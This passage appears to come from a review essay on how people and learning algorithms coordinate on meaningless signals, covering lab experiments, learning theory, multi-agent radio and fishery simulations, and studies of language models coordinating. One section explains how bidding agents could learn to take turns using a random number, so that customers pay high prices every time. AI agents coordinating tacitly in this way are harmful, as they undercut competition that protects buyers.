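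Results from the two treatments with highly correlated private signals contradict the theory. With this payoff formula, equilibrium choices should not depend on a private signal (apart from small effects of rounding), yet two of the six groups in each treatment settled on a rule that used one. Fehr and colleagues suggest that a signal's influence may rise smoothly with the chance that others see the same thing, instead of jumping when that chance reaches 100%. Six groups per treatment are too few to confirm this. The difference between strongly and weakly correlated private signals is statistically significant in a regression, but not in a simpler test comparing group averages.

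The small gain from correcting the mistake helps to explain why it lasted. Suppose signals match 90.5% of the time and everyone else chooses 10 after seeing 0 and 90 after seeing 100. A player who sees 0 would do best by choosing 18, but this would earn only about 1.2 points more per period than choosing 10, out of a possible 200. Each player therefore had almost no reason to abandon the rule, although the group lost about 12 points per player per period compared with always choosing 50. People who play for an hour may never notice such a small gain, but a program that played many more rounds might.

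Following the signal could also lower the scores of players who did not see it. In the treatment that showed the hidden number to most players, the best choice for those who saw nothing was 50, while their partners usually chose 0 or 100. In the two groups that followed the number, players averaged only about 150 and 157 points in periods when they did not see it.

Adding a private signal to a public one made coordination much harder. Players could have coordinated by ignoring the private signal, but many didn't. On average, their choices were 35 away from 50 when the two signals agreed and 26 away when they disagreed. The groups that did settle on a common strategy took a median of 42 periods. The two groups that chose 25 or 75 compromised between following the public signal and playing safe.

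### When one outcome is better or safer

In the Berlin game, every matching pair of numbers pays the same, so a group that has learned to follow a signal loses nothing by doing so. Other experiments tested what happens when one outcome is clearly better. Julie Beugnot and colleagues (2009) had groups of three choose between "work" and "strike" after one of the two was announced at random. Working paid more if everyone did it, and was at least as safe as striking. Fehr and colleagues report that the groups didn't coordinate on the announcement and converged to some extent on working.

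People have also followed advice selectively. Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma (2007) gave players private recommendations of the kind Aumann described. Following them paid more on average than any Nash equilibrium if the partner did the same. About 80% of players followed them, and the share was higher when the partner was a machine known to follow every recommendation. Cason and Sharma therefore attributed refusals to doubts about whether the partner would follow the recommendations. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich (2010) found that people followed recommendations that paid more than Nash equilibrium play, and learned to ignore those that paid badly or were not equilibria. Advice differs somewhat from a coin toss, though, because people may assume that an adviser means well.

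*Coordination Problems Triggered by Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Siebert and Yang, 2020) reports an experiment in which 87 participants, in groups of three, played a game whose best outcome was also the riskiest. Each player chose between B, which paid 7 euros for certain, and A, which paid 12 euros if the other two also chose A and nothing otherwise. A therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that both others choose it is above 7/12, or about 58%. In two treatments, participants saw a forecast that most people would choose A or a forecast that most would choose B, and they knew that the roll of a die determined which one appeared.

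The forecast in the first period happened to be B. Among players who saw no forecast, 76% chose A, compared with 53% in the treatment where B came up five times out of six and 37% in the treatment where the two forecasts were equally likely. After 40 periods, six of the seven groups without a forecast had settled on A, compared with 12 of the 22 groups with one. The differences in final outcomes are of borderline statistical significance, but their direction is worrying because a forecast that everyone knew to be random seems to have led some groups away from the better outcome.

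Four groups followed the die to the end, all of them in the treatment where it usually pointed to B. In most periods they earned 7 euros when they could have earned 12. One possible explanation, which the experiment can't confirm, is that these groups would otherwise have been stuck on B, and the rare forecast of A let them all risk choosing A at the same time.

### Bank runs in the laboratory

Arifovic and Jiang (2019), in *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, varied the tension between the better and the safer choice systematically. Ten depositors each had one dollar in a bank and decided whether to withdraw it or wait, as Ann and Ben did. Those who withdrew got a promised amount r, which was more than a dollar, as long as the bank had enough money. The rest of the money grew by a factor R, and those who waited shared it. If a share w of the depositors waits, each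 of them gets R × (1 − (1 − w)r) / w. This is more than r only if

w > R(r − 1) / (r(R − 1)).

The right-hand side is the share of depositors who must wait for waiting to be worthwhile. Arifovic and Jiang changed r to set this share at 20%, 70% or 90%, and ran six sessions with each value. If money left in the bank doubled, for example, promised amounts of about $1.11, $1.54 and $1.82 would give these shares. At the start of each period, every depositor saw a randomly generated forecast of high or low withdrawals, meaning above or below the level at which withdrawing and waiting pay the same. Following the forecast is an equilibrium in all three versions of the game.

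When only 20% of depositors had to wait, almost everyone waited whatever the forecast. Out of ten depositors, an average of 0.21 withdrew after a low forecast and 0.26 after a high one. When 90% had to wait, almost everyone withdrew, with averages of 8.09 and 8.78. The forecast had a large effect only in the middle version. In four of its six sessions, the group switched with the forecast for all 50 periods. On average, at most about two people withdrew when the forecast was low and about eight when it was high. In these sessions, the bank never ran out of money after a low forecast but ran out in 71% to 86% of periods with a high one.

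In an earlier experiment without forecasts, groups in this middle range were unpredictable. Some ended up waiting and others running. Arifovic and Jiang conclude that people look for a signal when they can't tell what the others will do. Ann, who should wait only if Ben is at least two-thirds likely to wait, is in roughly this position.

Arifovic and Jiang prepared people to believe the forecasts by running six practice periods in which they set the number of withdrawals in advance so that every forecast came true. But they did this in all three versions of the game, so the practice can't explain why only the middle group responded to the forecasts afterwards.

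It's unclear whether the forecasts in the middle version did harm. They caused repeated runs on a bank that could have paid everyone more if all had waited, but the two sessions where participants stopped following the forecasts ended up worse, with a run in nearly every period.

### Learning to follow a signal

Even if following a signal is an equilibrium, people who start out confused may never reach it. Arifovic and colleagues chose a game in which the researchers could work out where ordinary trial and error would lead. Each of the 72 participants ran a firm in a market of six, where a firm was more productive when the others employed more workers. Participants forecast the average employment at the other firms, and the computer hired the number of workers that would maximise profit if the forecast were right. Participants knew roughly how the economy worked but hadn't seen its equations.

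The computer hired 6.25 workers (the model allows fractions) if the forecast was below 11.5 and 16 if it was above 13, with a steep rise in between. Forecasts could therefore be exactly right at 6.25, at 16, or at a point near 12.5. The middle point is unstable. If everyone forecasts slightly above it, the firms hire more workers than forecast, so people who learn from their errors raise their forecasts further. If everyone forecasts slightly below it, the firms hire fewer than forecast and forecasts fall.

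Now suppose that people see a random announcement of "high" or "low" employment in each period and keep a separate forecast for each. After a "high" period they apply the rule

new "high" forecast = old "high" forecast + γ × (actual employment − old "high" forecast),

where γ is a fraction that sets the speed of learning, and they do the same for "low". If they start with a "high" forecast of 14 and a "low" forecast of 8, the first climbs to 16 and the second falls to 6.25, so they learn to follow the announcements. If they start with forecasts of 14 and 13, both climb to 16 and the announcements stop mattering. The outcome depends on whether the initial forecasts lie on opposite sides of 12.5.

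In the practice periods, participants saw average employment of about 15 with "high" announcements and about 7 with "low" ones, and weren't told that the experimenters had fixed these figures. In the next 50 periods, the announcements were random and employment depended only on the participants. In six sessions, the experimenters paid participants according to their firm's profit, which was 8 in the high state and about 3.1 in the low state. Four of these groups followed the announcements closely, even though everyone would have earned more by staying in the high state. Of the other two, one seemed to be settling on high employment and the other on low. In another six sessions, the experimenters paid participants for accurate forecasts, so they had no reason to prefer either state. Five of those groups followed the announcements and one settled on low employment.

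So people can keep associating an irrelevant signal with an outcome after the reason for the association has gone, even when this costs them money. These sessions provide less evidence about whether people would have formed the association without the practice periods.

The Berlin experiment had no practice periods of this kind, but early choices still predicted later ones. Among groups that saw both a public and a private signal, the average distance from 50 in the first five periods had a correlation of 0.84 with the average distance in the last five. In the treatments with highly correlated private information, the groups that ended up following their signals had also started further from 50. The two bank-run sessions that broke down showed a similar pattern. During early spells of low forecasts, too many people withdrew for the forecasts to come true. After period 20 in one session and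 period 26 in the other, depositors stopped trusting low forecasts and kept withdrawing.

### A coloured screen

Battiston and Harrison (2023), in *Believe it or Not*, studied what people need to know about one another to coordinate. They put 120 participants at Columbia University in groups of four for 80 rounds. In each round, someone drew a red or blue ball from an urn in front of everybody, and all the screens turned that colour. Each participant then invested in one of two assets, RED or BLUE. Each asset had a private "base value" for each participant, which the computer set by randomly splitting 5 dollars between the two. Participants earned the base value of the asset they chose, plus 5 dollars for each other group member who chose it.

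If everyone picked the asset with the higher base value, they would earn 11.50 dollars a round on average, compared with 17.50 if everyone followed the colour of the screen. They would also earn 17.50 if everyone always chose RED, whatever the screen showed.

Participants' choices were unrelated to the colour of the screen in the first rounds but matched it more than 90% of the time by the last rounds. In the final 20 rounds, 26 of the 30 groups matched the screen in over 76% of their choices, and no group chose either colour that often. People had settled on the random signal even though always choosing the same colour would have been simpler.

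After every 20 rounds, however, most participants saw a summary that included what they would have earned if the whole group had followed the colour on the screen. Matching rose sharply after the first summary. Battiston and Harrison left this hint out for five groups and found that including it made people more likely to follow the colour.

Information about other people's choices had the opposite effect. People who could see what others in their group had just chosen were less likely to follow the screen, although Battiston and Harrison had expected them to coordinate faster. One reason may be that these choices are hard to interpret, since a neighbour who chose RED while the screen was red might have been following the screen or might have had a high base value for RED. Duffy and Fisher found something similar in their double auctions, where traders could watch one another's bids and followed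 the coin less often.

### What decides the outcome

The evidence is strongest for two influences that experimenters varied directly while keeping the rest of the game almost the same. One is whether the signal is public. The Berlin groups reliably followed a signal when they knew their partners saw it too. The other is the appeal of a better or safer alternative. In the bank-run game, either most of a group or almost nobody responded to the same kind of forecast, depending on how many depositors had to wait.

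The role of early play is less certain. No experimenter assigned some groups a good start and others a bad one under otherwise identical conditions, so early and late choices may be similar partly because some groups had more people inclined to follow signals. But the learning rule that Arifovic and colleagues analysed gives good reason to think that early play itself affects later choices.

People seem to need a shared reading of a signal to coordinate on it, and the experimenters usually supplied one. The Berlin signals were numbers that players could choose, the colours of the Columbia screens were the names of the assets, and the other successful signals were forecasts of what people would do or of the result. The clearest cases where the experimenters did not supply a reading are the blinking square, whose effect is uncertain, and "sunshine" and "rain", which had no effect. These experiments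 give little reason to think that people will work out a meaning for an arbitrary signal by themselves, at least within an hour or so of play.

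## Can learning algorithms give a meaningless signal a meaning?

A learning program can face the same situation thousands of times and adjust a little after each one, whereas a person in a laboratory has an hour or two to work out what an arbitrary signal might mean. Theorists have shown that these repeated adjustments can be enough to give an irrelevant signal a meaning, as long as the learner keeps track of the signal. Computer scientists have since produced this effect in simulations of radio networks and fishing fleets.

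### How a small difference grows

Woodford's *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (1990) returns to Azariadis's economy, where the young work harder if they expect goods to be scarce when they are old. It replaces the assumption that people already know the equilibrium with a learning rule that moves a forecast part of the way towards each new observation. Under this rule the economy may converge to a sunspot equilibrium, even if people start out believing that the sunspot makes no significant difference.

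A toy economy shows how this can happen. Output is normally 1. Each percentage point by which people expect tomorrow's output to fall below normal raises today's output by two points, up to a limit of 20 points, and an expected surplus lowers it in the same way. An irrelevant sign reads "busy" or "slack" and changes on nine days out of ten. People keep separate running averages of output on busy and slack days, which by chance start at 1.01 and 0.99.

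On a busy day, people think there is a 90% chance that tomorrow will be slack. The slack-day forecast of 0.99 would lead them to produce 1.02 today, and the busy-day forecast of 1.01 would lead them to produce 0.98. Weighting these by their probabilities, they produce 0.9 × 1.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 1.016. On a slack day they produce 0.984. The gap between busy and slack days is wider than they had forecast, so they move their forecasts further apart, which widens the gap again. This stops only when the limit on output takes effect. People then produce 1.16 on busy days and 0.84 on slack days, and their forecasts are right.

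As in Azariadis's economy, today's signal has to help predict tomorrow's. With these numbers, the gap grows only if the sign changes on more than three days out of four. If it changes less often, the two averages merge.

Any gap between the first forecasts is enough, however small, whereas in the employment game that Arifovic and colleagues analysed, the forecasts had to lie on opposite sides of a tipping point. But people who kept a single average for all days would settle at an output of 1 and never discover that the sign could have mattered.

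### Which sunspots can be learned

Economists have a general test for this, called expectational stability. Take some set of forecasts, work out what would happen if everyone acted on them, and ask whether moving the forecasts slightly towards that result would bring them closer to the equilibrium. Evans, Honkapohja and Marimon (2004), in *Stable Sunspot Equilibria in a Cash-in-Advance Economy*, apply the test to an economy whose government pays its bills by printing money. Close to the normal state, its behaviour follows an equation of the form

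z today = β₀ × (forecast of z today) + β₁ × (forecast of z tomorrow) + a random shock,

where z is the distance of consumption from normal. A sunspot equilibrium with two states, like busy and slack, passes the test if β₀ < 1 and β₀ + β₁ < 1. The second inequality means that if everyone raised their forecasts by one unit, the outcome would rise by less than one unit. Otherwise a forecast that was too high would lead to a result that was higher still, and learners would chase it away from the equilibrium. In the toy economy β₀ is 0 and β₁ is −2, so it passes easily.

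The same two inequalities decide whether people can learn the ordinary steady state. The two outcomes can therefore both be learnable in one economy, and Evans and colleagues point out that the result then depends on whether the agents' forecasting method allows for the sunspot. For AI agents, this means the choice of inputs matters, because a program that never receives the time of day can't learn to respond to it.

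Evans and colleagues also simulated the full economy, starting with forecasts 0.01 above the steady value in one sunspot state and 0.01 below it in the other. The forecasts moved apart and then settled. Output ended up 11% higher in one state than in the other, and expected inflation over the next period was 20% in one state and 186% in the other. Government spending equalled 19% of the economy's available labour time. If it had been below about 5%, there would have been no sunspot equilibria near the steady state.

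Many sunspot equilibria fail the test. In the same economy, agents cannot learn any equilibrium in which consumption depends on both its own past value and a sunspot. Evans and McGough (2019) review further failures in *Stable near-rational sunspot equilibria*, including several models that economists had used to explain business cycles. Other sunspot equilibria are learnable only if the signal changes with the right regularity, as the sign had to in the toy economy. In the simplified, linear versions of these models, the regularity has to be exact, which made some economists doubt that real signals would qualify. Evans and McGough show that exactness is required only because of the simplification. In a nonlinear economy whose agents use simple linear forecasts, a range of regularities will do.

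### Learning from the other players

In these economies, each person learns about a market average. A few agents who meet repeatedly can instead learn about one another. The results for this case are more general but less informative about any particular signal.

In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) consider two players who each forecast the other's next move and choose the best reply to that forecast. They require only that the forecasts be calibrated. If Ann and Ben play the bank game every day, this means that on the days when Ann puts the chance that Ben withdraws at 30%, he withdraws about 30% of the time. Foster and Vohra prove that the long-run frequencies of the players' joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, even though no device gives the players suggestions.

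In the bank game, Ann withdraws only when she forecasts a probability above one-third that Ben will withdraw. Because her forecasts are calibrated, Ben's actual rate of withdrawal on the days she withdrew equals the average of her forecasts for those days, so it is also above one-third. Withdrawing was therefore her best choice for those days taken together. The same argument applies to the days on which she waited, and to Ben. So neither player can gain by replacing one action with the other wherever it occurs, which is the condition that defines a correlated equilibrium.

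The theorem doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium the players will reach. Foster and Vohra show that in almost every game, some calibrated forecasting rule leads to each correlated equilibrium.

Foster and Vohra also describe an exception in which a meaningless signal harms a player. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player always forecasts a 50% chance that the other will show heads, both choices look equally good. Suppose both players break the tie by the round number, choosing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. The coins then match every time and the same player always loses, yet both forecasts remain perfectly calibrated because heads comes up half the time. The loser could have avoided this by noticing that the opponent's choices followed the round number. Foster and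 Vohra exclude such cases by assuming that players always break ties in the same way.

In Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, agents use regret instead of forecasts. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned if it had taken a different action every time it took its latest one. In the earlier pricing game, matching on a high price pays 3, matching on a low price pays 2 and a mismatch pays nothing. Suppose a seller has priced low on six of the past ten days, and its rival priced low on three of those six and high on the other three. The seller earned 6 on those six days and would have earned 9 by pricing high, so its regret is 3, or 0.3 per day over the ten days. If it priced low yesterday, it switches to the high price today with a probability proportional to that regret. If the rule divides average regret by a constant of 10,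 for example, the probability is 3%. If the regret is zero or negative, the seller keeps the same price.

If every agent follows this rule, the frequencies of joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The agents need no other device because they all see the same past, which Hart and Mas-Colell call a "natural coordination device". For example, suppose each of two sellers prices high with probability 90% after some histories and 10% after other, equally common ones. The sellers choose independently each day, but their prices match on 82% of days overall, compared with 50% for two unconnected sellers who each price high half the time.

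The agents may not need to watch one another. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a version for players who know only their own available actions and the payoffs they have received. Any pattern that their average play keeps returning to is again a correlated equilibrium.

These theorems make correlation without a device unsurprising, but they don't show that learners will learn to act on a random number. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so play can approach the set of correlated equilibria without depending on any signal. Under the first of the two regret rules, average play either settles on a single Nash equilibrium in which each agent repeats one action, or keeps straying slightly outside the set forever. Past play is also at best a borderline case of a meaningless signal, since it is evidence of how the others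 behave.

### A radio channel and a "stupid" signal

Cigler and Faltings (2013), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, gave learners a random number directly. In their simplest case, two agents want to transmit over one radio channel. An agent that transmits alone earns 1. If both transmit, the messages collide and each agent loses c for the power it wasted.

| | B stays quiet | B transmits |
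|---|---|---|
| **A stays quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A transmits** | 1, 0 | −c, −c |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent always transmits and the other always stays quiet, which uses the channel fully but gives everything to one agent. In the third, each transmits with probability 1/(1 + c). That treats them equally, but the collisions cancel out the gains and both earn 0 on average. A referee could do better by tossing a coin each time to decide who transmits. Cigler and Faltings wanted the agents to coordinate without a referee.

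Their substitute is a random whole number that every agent can see and that has nothing to do with the game. They call it a "stupid" signal and suggest taking it from a common clock or the decimal part of a stock price. Each agent keeps and updates a table that lists, for each value of the signal, which channel to use or whether to stay quiet.

1. At the start, each agent picks a random channel for every value of the signal.
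2. When a value comes up, an agent whose entry names a channel transmits on it. If it succeeds, it keeps the entry. If there is a collision, it changes the entry to "quiet" with probability p.
3. An agent whose entry is "quiet" listens to a random channel. If the channel is free, the agent writes it into the entry for that value. If it is busy, the entry stays the same.

Here is a short run with two agents, one channel, two signal values and p equal to one-half.

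| Round | Signal | What happens | Entries for 0 afterwards | Entries for 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Both transmit and collide. A backs off and B doesn't | A quiet, B transmits | Both transmit |
| 2 | 1 | Both transmit and collide. Both back off | A quiet, B transmits | Both quiet |
| 3 | 0 | B transmits alone. A finds the channel busy | A quiet, B transmits | Both quiet |
| 4 | 1 | Neither transmits. Both find the channel free | A quiet, B transmits | Both transmit |
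| 5 | 1 | Both transmit and collide. B backs off and A doesn't | A quiet, B transmits | A transmits, B quiet |
| 6 | 1 | A transmits alone. B finds the channel busy | A quiet, B transmits | A transmits, B quiet |

From here on nothing changes. The number 0 has come to mean "B's turn" and 1 "A's turn". Neither agent can gain if it alone departs from its table, because transmitting out of turn would cause a collision and lose it c. In another run the meanings could just as well be reversed, since they depend only on who happened to back off first. People in the experiments seemed to need a shared reading from outside, such as a forecast or a number they could choose, whereas these agents arrive at one by chance.

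The process is quick. With one channel and one signal value, each collision removes a fraction p of the competing agents on average, so with p at one-half, 64 agents shrink to one or none after about six collisions. If all of them drop out, they notice the free channel and start again. Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected number of rounds grows only in proportion to log N / (p(1 − p)), where N is the number of agents. With C channels and K signal values, the bound is proportional to

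(K log K + 2K) × C/(1 − p) × (C + (log N)/p).

This is a polynomial-time result, so the waiting time doesn't grow exponentially as the problem gets bigger. The K log K appears because the agents must wait for even the rarest values to come up often enough. In simulations, the time grew roughly in proportion to K.

More signal values also make the outcome fairer, because wins tend to even out over more contests. With N agents, C channels and K signal values, the agents compete separately for the channels under each value, and each agent wins with probability C/N. If two agents share one channel, there is a 50% chance that one agent wins under both of two values, but only a 1 in 512 chance that one wins under all of ten. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when everyone gets the same share, and find that it equals CK / (CK + N − C). For 64 agents sharing one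 channel, 64 signal values give an index of only about 0.5, and raising it above 0.9 takes more than 567. If the same agents share 32 channels, ten values are enough to exceed 0.9.

The arrangement still works when agents sometimes misread the signal. In the simulations, channel use dropped only when each agent saw a wrong number in about one round in ten. New arrivals cause more trouble. When newcomers to a single channel began by transmitting on every signal value, the last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times the traffic of the first quarter, and when newcomers joined cautiously, the last quarter got about a fifth as much as the first. Other engineers later used the algorithm in a real wireless network, with the transmitted data as the signal, and carried two to three times as much traffic as with a standard random-access method.

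Cigler and Faltings programmed these agents with a table entry for every signal value and assumed that all of them would follow the rule. The agents did not discover on their own that a random number could be useful. An agent that never backed off would win the channel on every value, and the others would do best to stay off that channel. The agents also don't hold beliefs about one another in any ordinary sense. If somebody told agent A that B could no longer see the number, A would carry on as before until it detected a collision or a free channel. When Cigler and Faltings ran two general-purpose regret algorithms, one of them Hart and Mas-Colell's, on the same problem without a signal, the agents always eventually avoided collisions, but the same agents kept the channels permanently and the rest got nothing.

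### Fishing by numbers

Learners that have no such table can also come to use an arbitrary number. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated up to 64 boats fishing the same waters. A separate small neural network controlled each boat. The networks learned by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. The reward was the income from the boat's own catch, sold at a fixed price. Each network received only its last effort, its last reward and a number that counted up to a limit and then started again. It received no information about the fish stock or the other boats.

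The stock changes from one period to the next according to

next stock = x × e^(r(1 − x/S)),

where x is the stock left after fishing, S is the level at which an unfished stock would settle, and r, the growth rate, was 1 in most runs. The boats' combined effort determines what share of the stock they catch. Suppose S is 100 tonnes and the boats take 40%. The remaining 60 tonnes grow to about 90. If they take 40% every period, the stock settles at about 82 tonnes and they land about 33 tonnes each time. If they try harder and take 60%, the stock settles at about 21 tonnes and they land only about 13. At anything above 63% the fish die out. Each boat keeps what it catches, while the damage to the stock falls on all of them.

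With four boats and a signal that ran from 1 to 4, the networks learned to take turns. The first and third boats fished on 1 and 3, and the second and fourth fished on 2 and 4. Without the signal, all four boats fished in every period at about 40% effort. Two boats with a signal from 1 to 3 took turns fishing on 1 and 2 and both rested on 3, perhaps because this let the stock recover. In larger fleets with the signal, between 38% and 61% of the boats were nearly idle at any time and 28% to 44% were fishing hard. Without it, nearly all boats in a fleet did much the same thing.

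Danassis and colleagues report that the signal raised the total catch by 258% on average and by as much as 3,306%. The median gain was about 19%, and four of the 44 settings account for about three-quarters of the average. In three of those four, the boats wiped out the fish early only when they had no signal. In the fourth, the fish survived either way, but the fleet caught far more with the signal. The largest gain came from eight boats in a very poor fishery. Without the signal they wiped out the fish after about 11 periods, and with it they kept fishing for an average of 491 of a possible 500. Where fish were most plentiful, the signal added less than 20%, and in the very poorest fisheries the stock collapsed even with the signal. In one setting with only two boats, the catch was about 9% lower with the signal than without it.

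The networks did respond to the number itself. Danassis and colleagues measured how strongly each boat's effort depended on it, and the dependence was strongest where fish were scarce but the fleet could still avoid wiping them out. The number of possible values didn't have to match the number of boats. For 32 boats, signals with 16, 23, 32, 41 and 48 values all helped, and those with more values tended to help more.

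It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from sharing the signal, because the main comparison was between fleets with a common number and fleets without one. A boat with a private counter could also alternate between fishing and resting, and that alone may explain some of the gain. A useful control would give each boat its own counter, with the counters drifting relative to one another. The learning method also matters, since fleets using a different deep-learning algorithm failed to find any sustainable pattern, with or without the signal.

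Still, the networks received the number as just another input, with no indication that it had anything to do with taking turns. A rota emerged because boats that used the number caught more. This is closer than the radio algorithm to what might happen by accident among commercial agents, since developers often give agents a clock without intending them to coordinate with it.

### The same rota at an auction

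The payoff table for the radio channel also describes some contests between bidders. Suppose two firms can compete for a contract in an open auction, where each hears the other's offers, and preparing to bid costs c. A firm that bids alone gets the contract at a high price and makes a profit of 1 after its costs. If both bid, they push the price down until the winner only just covers the cost of the work, so each loses c. A firm that doesn't bid gets 0. These payoffs match the table, with "transmit" replaced by "bid", so agents using Cigler and Faltings's rule would learn to take turns here as well. The random number would decide who bids, and the customer would pay the high price every time.

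Cigler and Faltings list auctions among the situations where agents need to spread out, because a buyer who can choose between several simultaneous auctions prefers one with few other bidders, where the price is usually lower. They rightly treat this as a coordination problem for the bidders, but the sellers receive less money when the bidders solve it.

Whether taking turns does harm therefore depends on who was benefiting from the collisions. When two radios transmit at once, both messages are lost and nobody benefits. In the simulated fishery, the price was fixed and the total catch usually rose, so consumers would have benefited along with the fishers. In an auction, the collision is competition between bidders, which protects the customer. A learning rule that responds only to its own successes and failures treats all three cases alike.

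The rota is less stable if the firms submit sealed bids. The firm whose turn it is would ask for a high price, and the other could bid slightly less and win the contract with almost the full profit. The firms could still use the random number to decide whose turn it was, but they would also need a reason not to undercut each other, such as the threat of a price war in later auctions.

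## Do language models coordinate without a signal, and do they use one when it is offered?

The radio agents needed a run of collisions before a number meant anything to them. Language models may need less practice, because they learn from much the same human text and so start with many of the same associations. In experiments, they often match one another's choices without a signal. Hardly anyone has tested whether they would follow a random signal because they expect others to follow it.

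### Copies playing copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play about 53,000 games against copies of themselves. Each copy knew that the other players ran the same model, but played every game only once, with no messages and no record of earlier games. Sinishaw and colleagues also rotated the names of the actions, so that a model that habitually chose the first option would not seem to be coordinating.

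They scored each game on a scale from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best. A score of 0 is what the players would earn together in the worst equilibrium in which they all behave alike. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. The other 11 were small models that anyone can download. Many of these did fairly well when the players were rewarded for choosing the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. In games between teams, which only the small models played, most scores fell below zero once there were three actions to choose from.

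Two copies of a model can match more reliably than they can differ. Suppose each independently chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. They match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 if both always choose A. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one-half. So if their identical reasoning leads to a definite answer, they are certain to match, even when they need to differ.

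An outside signal could therefore help most when copies need to differ. A device that privately sent "A" to one copy and "B" to the other would raise their success from at most 50% to 100%. A public coin would not be enough, because two copies that have both seen heads are still identical. They would also need distinct labels, such as player numbers, so that heads could mean "Player 1 takes A". *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) shows something similar for players that always respond identically to the same input and the same random bits. Without randomness, such players cannot get the best payoff in a game that requires them to differ.

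Gemini's copies seem to have found some way to tell themselves apart. With six actions available, Gemini averaged 1.00 across all the scored games, including the one where players had to choose different actions. Copies choosing with the same probabilities could not have done that. Perhaps they used their labels as Player 1 and Player 2, which would be an extrinsic signal, though one that never changes.

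No signal can help rational players in the prisoner's dilemma, yet most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so their play was not a correlated equilibrium. The models may have cooperated because they reasoned that a copy of themselves would do whatever they did, or because their training made them cooperative. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the models against opponents that weren't copies, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

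### Labels and lists

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how labels affect coordination between two copies of a model. The copies had to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, within ten steps. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With the model's sampling randomness switched off, copies with identical descriptions completed 0.7% of episodes. Naming them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, although the names carried no information about the balls.

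The arbitrary names helped these copies take different parts only when a special prompt told them to work out from the scene and their roles how to divide the task. With an ordinary prompt and no sampling randomness, agents named Leader and Follower completed no episodes.

In another version, a ball counted only if both agents chose it in the same step. Agents with an ordinary prompt succeeded in 97% of episodes when they saw the same list of targets, and in none when one of them saw the list in reverse. They were picking the target at the top, so their success depended on the order of the list, which doesn't affect anyone's payoff. They kept doing this even when the rules warned that the two lists might differ, which suggests they acted more out of habit than because they expected their partner to do the same.

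The special prompt changed this. When two agents saw the same list of balls, they followed its order in 94% of their decisions. When one saw the list in reverse and the rules included a warning that the orders might differ, they instead sorted the colours by name in 62% of decisions. Across all the scenarios with reversed lists, they succeeded 93% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can drop an arbitrary cue when its partner may not share it, although the prompt steered the agents towards looking for a common order. A sunspot test would go further by reshuffling a shared list at random and checking whether both agents followed the new order.

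### Answers that stand out

Matching is easier still when one answer is more prominent than the rest. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second had to match an unseen partner, and a third had to differ from one. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of a model, gave the same answer.

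| Task | People | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The models often agreed even when they had no reason to, but they also changed their answers when the task required them to match. They said 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 79% of the time when they had to match. Shared habits can't explain that increase, because the most common answer changed. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of the same model, but showed the same overall pattern.

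Models from different companies can still fail to coordinate. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal test of five models from five companies, found that all five chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10. But over 75 prompts, even the most successful model, GPT-5, matched an average of only 1.84 of the other four.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the answer that stood out often depended on culture. The models tended to favour options that were central in some way. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, they matched or outperformed people.

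Longer reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Aharon and colleagues count this as a failure, but two agents who saw the same shuffled list would match if both chose the first option. Their choice would change with every shuffle, so the list order would act as a sunspot. Otherwise, these experiments test focal points, not sunspots, because the prominent answer stays the same from one game to the next.

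### Names and majorities

Groups of language models can also settle on an arbitrary choice by interacting repeatedly. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name from a list. The population came to use a single name, although no agent could see the whole population. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference between them. This bias arose from the interaction, so testing agents one at a time would have missed it.

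The agents build this convention from past play. An accident in the early rounds may decide which name they adopt, but they respond to what their partners did, which is real evidence about what partners will do next. Once the name has spread, nothing outside the group changes it.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied larger groups, in which agents could see everybody's current choice. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions, assigned at random. One agent at a time then looked at the others' opinions and chose again. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

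P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the first opinion's share minus the second's, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that m is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent chooses the majority opinion about 60% of the time, which merely preserves the split. If β is 3.75, it does so about 82% of the time, and the majority grows quickly.

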